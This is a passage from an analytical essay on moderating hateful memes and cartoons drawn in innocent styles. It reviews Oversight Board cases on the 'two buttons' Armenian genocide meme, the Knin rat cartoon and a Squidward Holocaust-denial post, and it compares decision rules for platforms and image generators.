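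Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, offers a method for doubtful requests. The model should imagine all the people who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would work best across all of them. This method suits a request to redraw an old propaganda cartoon, since a teacher and a vigilante could word it identically.

None of these rules directly addresses an innocent style. Decisions about individual posts are more informative, and the most detailed come from the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation. Meta must follow the Board's decision on a post but not its recommendations.

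### The "two buttons" meme

On 24 December 2020 a Facebook user in the United States posted a version of a well-known meme in which a sweating cartoon character can't decide which of two red buttons to press. The user had replaced the character's face with a Turkish flag. The label on one button denied the Armenian genocide, and the label on the other said the victims were terrorists who deserved it.

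Two moderators reviewed the comment and chose different rules. One called it hate speech and the other called it cruel and insensitive content. Facebook gave the user the second reason when it removed the meme. After an appeal, the company (now called Meta) decided that hate speech was the correct reason but didn't tell the user.

Facebook argued that the second button accused Armenians of being criminals because of their ethnicity. It allowed people to repeat hateful statements to condemn them, but only if their intention was clear. It thought the sweating character could be condemning the statements or embracing them. It had also dropped a general exception for humour, because it couldn't define what is funny in a way that moderators could apply at scale. It still had a narrower exception for satire but hadn't published it.

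In the *"Two buttons" meme* decision (2021), a majority of the Oversight Board overturned the removal. It considered the meme's two statements together, in a format people commonly use to expose contradictions. The Turkish government can't consistently claim both that the genocide never happened and that the victims deserved it. The flag identified the government as the target, and a "thinking face" emoji above the meme suggested sarcasm. A minority found the intention too unclear to qualify for an exception.

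The meme reverses the usual problem of compositional harm, because one part is hateful on its own but the whole mocks that part. A detector or moderator that flags every work with a harmful part will always wrongly flag memes like this.

The Board recommended that Facebook:

- publish its satire exception
- give moderators enough time, and access to local experts, to judge satire
- let users say in an appeal that a post is satire, and send such appeals to a human first
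- tell users which rule it actually applied.

Gizmodo's *Facebook Will Clarify Its 'Satire Exception' for Moderating Content* reports that Facebook agreed to add its satire exception to its public rules. But on its own page about the case, *Comment related to Armenian people and the Armenian genocide*, Meta says it doesn't allow hate speech "even in the context of satire". Both can be true if satire that criticises a hateful idea isn't hate speech, but a user who read only Meta's page would reasonably conclude that no exception existed.

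### The rats of Knin

In December 2021 a Facebook page that described itself as a Croatian news portal posted an edited Disney cartoon of the Pied Piper. The town was Knin instead of Hamelin, and the piper came from the village of Čavoglave. The narrator said that the rats wanted a "pure rat country" and persecuted the townspeople, until the piper led them into a tractor and they vanished forever.

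The cartoon never mentions Serbs, but anyone who knows the history can easily recognise its references. Knin was the capital of a breakaway Serb state during the war of 1991 to 1995. Croatian forces retook the town in Operation Storm, and some Serbs fled on tractors. Čavoglave is associated with an anti-Serb war song, and the rats sing about a Serbian commander from the Second World War.

The video had more than 380,000 views, and users reported it 397 times. Croatian-speaking reviewers assessed it about 40 times, each time deciding that it broke no rule, and none of them sent it to a specialist team. After enough of these mistaken decisions, an automatic system began to reject new reports without another review.

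Meta changed its mind twice after the Board took up the case. It first decided that the video broke the spirit of its hate speech policy but not the letter, because it thought the policy covered only attacks that openly name a group. It later concluded that the policy had always covered implied attacks and that every earlier review had been wrong. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Video of an Edited Cartoon* mentions only an initial review and a further one.

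In its *Knin cartoon* decision (2022), the Oversight Board held that the video compared Serbs to rats and celebrated their violent expulsion. It cited comments as evidence that viewers had understood this message. One commenter asked whether the makers realised how much damage they were doing to Croatians who live in Serbia. Meta had argued that a call for expulsion is not necessarily a call for violence, but the Board also found a veiled threat, because the cartoon recalled a real military operation.

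The Board inferred from the reviewers' consistency that they thought the rule required an explicit comparison. That is plausible, particularly as Meta's own policy team first read the rule the same way. Some reviewers may have missed the references or sympathised with the video, but this is unlikely to explain all of the decisions. If the Board is right, the main fault was in the instructions, and a detector trained on those reviewers' labels would have learned to allow the cartoon too.

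The Board recommended that Meta tell its reviewers to treat an implied reference to a group like an explicit one when people would reasonably understand it, which is a version of the foreseeable-reading standard. It also recommended that Meta notify people who reported a post when it later reverses its decision on that post, since none of the 397 reports had led to such a notice.

### Squidward and Holocaust denial

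In September 2020 an Instagram user posted a picture of Squidward, a character from the children's series *SpongeBob SquarePants*. A speech bubble headed "Fun Facts About The Holocaust" disputed the number of victims and claimed that the chimneys at Auschwitz were built after the war.

Meta's rules didn't explicitly ban Holocaust denial until 12 October 2020, about a month after the post appeared. Users reported the post six times, four before the change and two after. Automated systems cleared or closed four of the reports, and human reviewers approved the post in response to the other two. The first approval may have been correct under the old rules, but the second, in response to a report from May 2023, was wrong. Meta also closed an appeal automatically that month, under a policy it had introduced early in the COVID-19 pandemic to reduce reviewers' work.

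The person who posted the picture told the Board that they were a comedian parodying the far right. But they had told critics of the post at the time that its claims were "real history". As with Trump's remark about Clinton's emails, the setting was better evidence than the later explanation.

Meta removed the post once the Oversight Board selected the case, and acknowledged in its *Holocaust Denial Post* that it had left the post up in error. The Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024) confirmed that the post broke the rules. Outside experts told the Board that all the post's claims were familiar forms of denial or distortion.

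This case needed much less interpretation than the Knin cartoon. The claims were in plain English and would have been just as false in a typed post, so a reviewer could ignore Squidward. The cartoon may have made the post look like a joke, but there is no evidence that it influenced the reviewers.

The Board also commissioned a study of Holocaust denial on Meta's platforms, which found that posts with open terms such as "Holohoax" had declined markedly since October 2020. Some users replaced vowels with symbols, and others used memes and cartoons, including the Squidward format, to imply denial instead of stating it. The Board suggested that they were trying to evade enforcement. If so, removing explicit denial pushes some people towards the material that is hardest to detect.

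Meta's reviewers could label a post as hate speech but not specifically as Holocaust denial, so the company couldn't measure how well it enforced its ban on such denial. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta start measuring this and publicly confirm whether the pandemic policies had ended. A similar label for hateful cartoons and memes would let a company measure whether these get past its checks more often than plain text.

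### Meta's later rules and cases

Meta has also overlooked memes that needed hardly any interpretation. Meta's *Hateful Memes Video Montage* (2024) describes a Facebook video of racist, antisemitic and homophobic memes, some with open slurs. The video's caption predicted that Facebook would remove it, but Meta left it up until the Board pointed it out.

In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech. By February, Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* called the policy "Hateful Conduct". The company also announced that its automated systems would focus on illegal and severe violations, and would usually wait for a user's report before acting on milder ones. This should reduce false alarms, but it suits hateful jokes poorly because people are less likely to recognise them as hostile. Reports don't guarantee a correct decision either, as the 397 reports about Knin show.

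In April 2025 the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decisions to leave up three posts from the previous summer's anti-immigrant riots in Britain. Two contained pictures that appeared to be AI-generated. One showed a giant man in a Union Jack T-shirt chasing several Muslim men, and text in the picture gave a time and place to gather. Because that text connected the chase to a real event, the exaggerated style was no reason to treat the picture as a harmless fantasy.

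### Four ways to decide

These cases suggest four possible rules for a harmful-looking work in a benign style:

- ignore the style and judge the content
- treat a benign style as making things worse when children are the likely audience
- accept satire as a defence
- judge the likely effect in context.

To compare the rules, suppose a service receives three requests. A teacher wants the *Vancouver Sun*'s 1914 cartoon, which shows Indian immigrants as a tidal wave, redrawn as a picture-book page for a class of ten-year-olds. A satirist wants a cartoon of panicking officials piling up sandbags against a "tidal wave" that turns out to be one tired family with a suitcase. Someone else wants the cartoon in which a well-dressed cat sweeps drunken cats in green hats into the sea. Assume the service should draw the first two and refuse the third.

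| Rule | Teacher's cartoon | Sandbag satire | Cats on the pier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the style | Wrongly refused | Allowed, if the judge understands the joke | Refused |
| Children make it worse | Wrongly refused | Perhaps refused, because it looks like a picture book | Refused only if children are likely to see it |
| Satire is a defence | No help, because it isn't satire | Allowed | Wrongly allowed, if the user's word is enough |
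| Likely effect in context | Allowed | Allowed | Perhaps allowed, if few people will see it |

A rule that ignores the style works well on the cats, for the same reason that rewriting animals as people helped a detector. It would also have caught Squidward. But the teacher's cartoon is hostile in any style, so the rule needs a separate exception for education. It can also discard a format that changes the meaning, as with the two buttons, which are only a pair of hateful statements without the meme. And it gives no basis for objecting to the Ghibli-style pictures of real deaths, where the gentle style is the problem.

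The rule about children only makes an existing rule stricter, so it changes nothing when adults share the cats among themselves. It restricts the teacher most, because the audience is a class of children, even though they will see the picture with an explanation. Applying it also requires guessing who will see the work. A platform can use the uploader's label, as Chinese commentators have proposed, but a generator usually can't. The safeguards for minors that OpenAI introduced with its 2025 generator depend on the user's age, not on who sees the picture later.

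The satire rule protects the sandbag cartoon, but it needs a test for satire, or anyone could claim its protection, as the user who posted Squidward tried to. Facebook's unpublished definition required irony, exaggeration, mockery or absurdity with the intent to expose or criticise people, behaviour or opinions. A moderator can apply part of this definition by asking who looks ridiculous, which is the officials in the sandbag cartoon and only the Irish in the pier scene. This test would rule out a false claim of satire for the cats, but it won't settle every case, since even the Board split over the two buttons.

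Judging the likely effect makes the fewest mistakes here, provided the judge has the necessary information. It resembles the method behind the five elements of dangerous speech. But if violence is the only effect that counts, the pier cartoon may pass on a small account with no angry followers. The Squidward post had fewer than 500 views, so it would probably have passed too. A wider rule could include humiliation, but then moderators would have to estimate how distressing a picture is, and people disagree a lot about that.

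A single post can also do too little harm to justify removing it, even when thousands of similar posts do serious damage. In an earlier decision about Zwarte Piet, a blackface character in a Dutch children's festival, a majority of the Oversight Board held that Meta could sometimes remove posts for their cumulative harm, even if they didn't directly incite violence. The majority also thought that labels and warning screens wouldn't have been enough. Removing posts for cumulative harm answers the objection about small accounts, but it weakens the rule's main advantage, which is that moderators can treat the same picture differently in different settings.

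### Why a generator may need a different rule

A platform can apply the effect rule because it has the caption, the account and the replies. The Board used all of these, but it found much of its evidence in the works themselves.

| Case | Evidence in the work | Evidence around it |
|---|---|---|
| Two buttons | The flag, the sweating character and the contradictory statements | The "thinking face" emoji |
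| Knin cartoon | The rats, the place names, the songs and the tractor | The caption and viewers' comments |
| Squidward | The false claims | The reply that they were "real history" |

A generator with good background knowledge could therefore have reached or come close to the Board's verdict in all three cases. Not knowing the audience is a weak reason to generate the Knin cartoon, because the target is clear from the cartoon itself.

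The audience matters more when one picture has very different uses, like the teacher's cartoon. The provider then has to choose a response for everyone who sends that request. Suppose that a share p of them would misuse the picture. Let H be the harm that refusing prevents in each of those cases, and B the loss to each legitimate user who receives a refusal. Refusing does more good than harm if

p × H > (1 − p) × B

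If preventing one misuse is worth refusing 20 teachers, the provider should refuse when the share of people who would misuse the picture, p, is more than 1 in 21, or about 5%. H covers only the harm that refusing prevents, so it is low for a 1914 cartoon that anyone can copy from an archive and higher for a new hateful cartoon about last week's attack. For the cats on the pier, p is probably high too, because few people have a legitimate use for a new cartoon like that. Nobody has good measurements of p or H, but the formula at least shows what a provider assumes when it refuses.

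A generator's decision should therefore depend mostly on the finished work. It should refuse when someone who knows the codes and the history, and who has seen the request and any earlier panels, would see the work as an attack on a group. If such a picture also has common legitimate uses, the generator should draw it unless the request reveals a plan to incite people. It could write the date and origin into the image so that they remain when the image is shared.

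Platforms and image generators also differ in how they can correct a mistake. Facebook could restore the Armenian meme after an appeal, and the Board could ask it to give moderators more time and local advice. A user who wants a picture within seconds will rarely wait for an appeal or a longer review, so a satirist who is wrongly refused will usually give up or go to another service. A platform can also lower a post's reach or add an age limit, while a generator has little control over an image once the user has downloaded it.

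A generator and a platform can therefore make different decisions about the same picture and both be correct. If the teacher's drawing ends up in a vigilante leader's group chat with a new caption, the platform should remove that copy, even though it was right to generate the drawing for the teacher.
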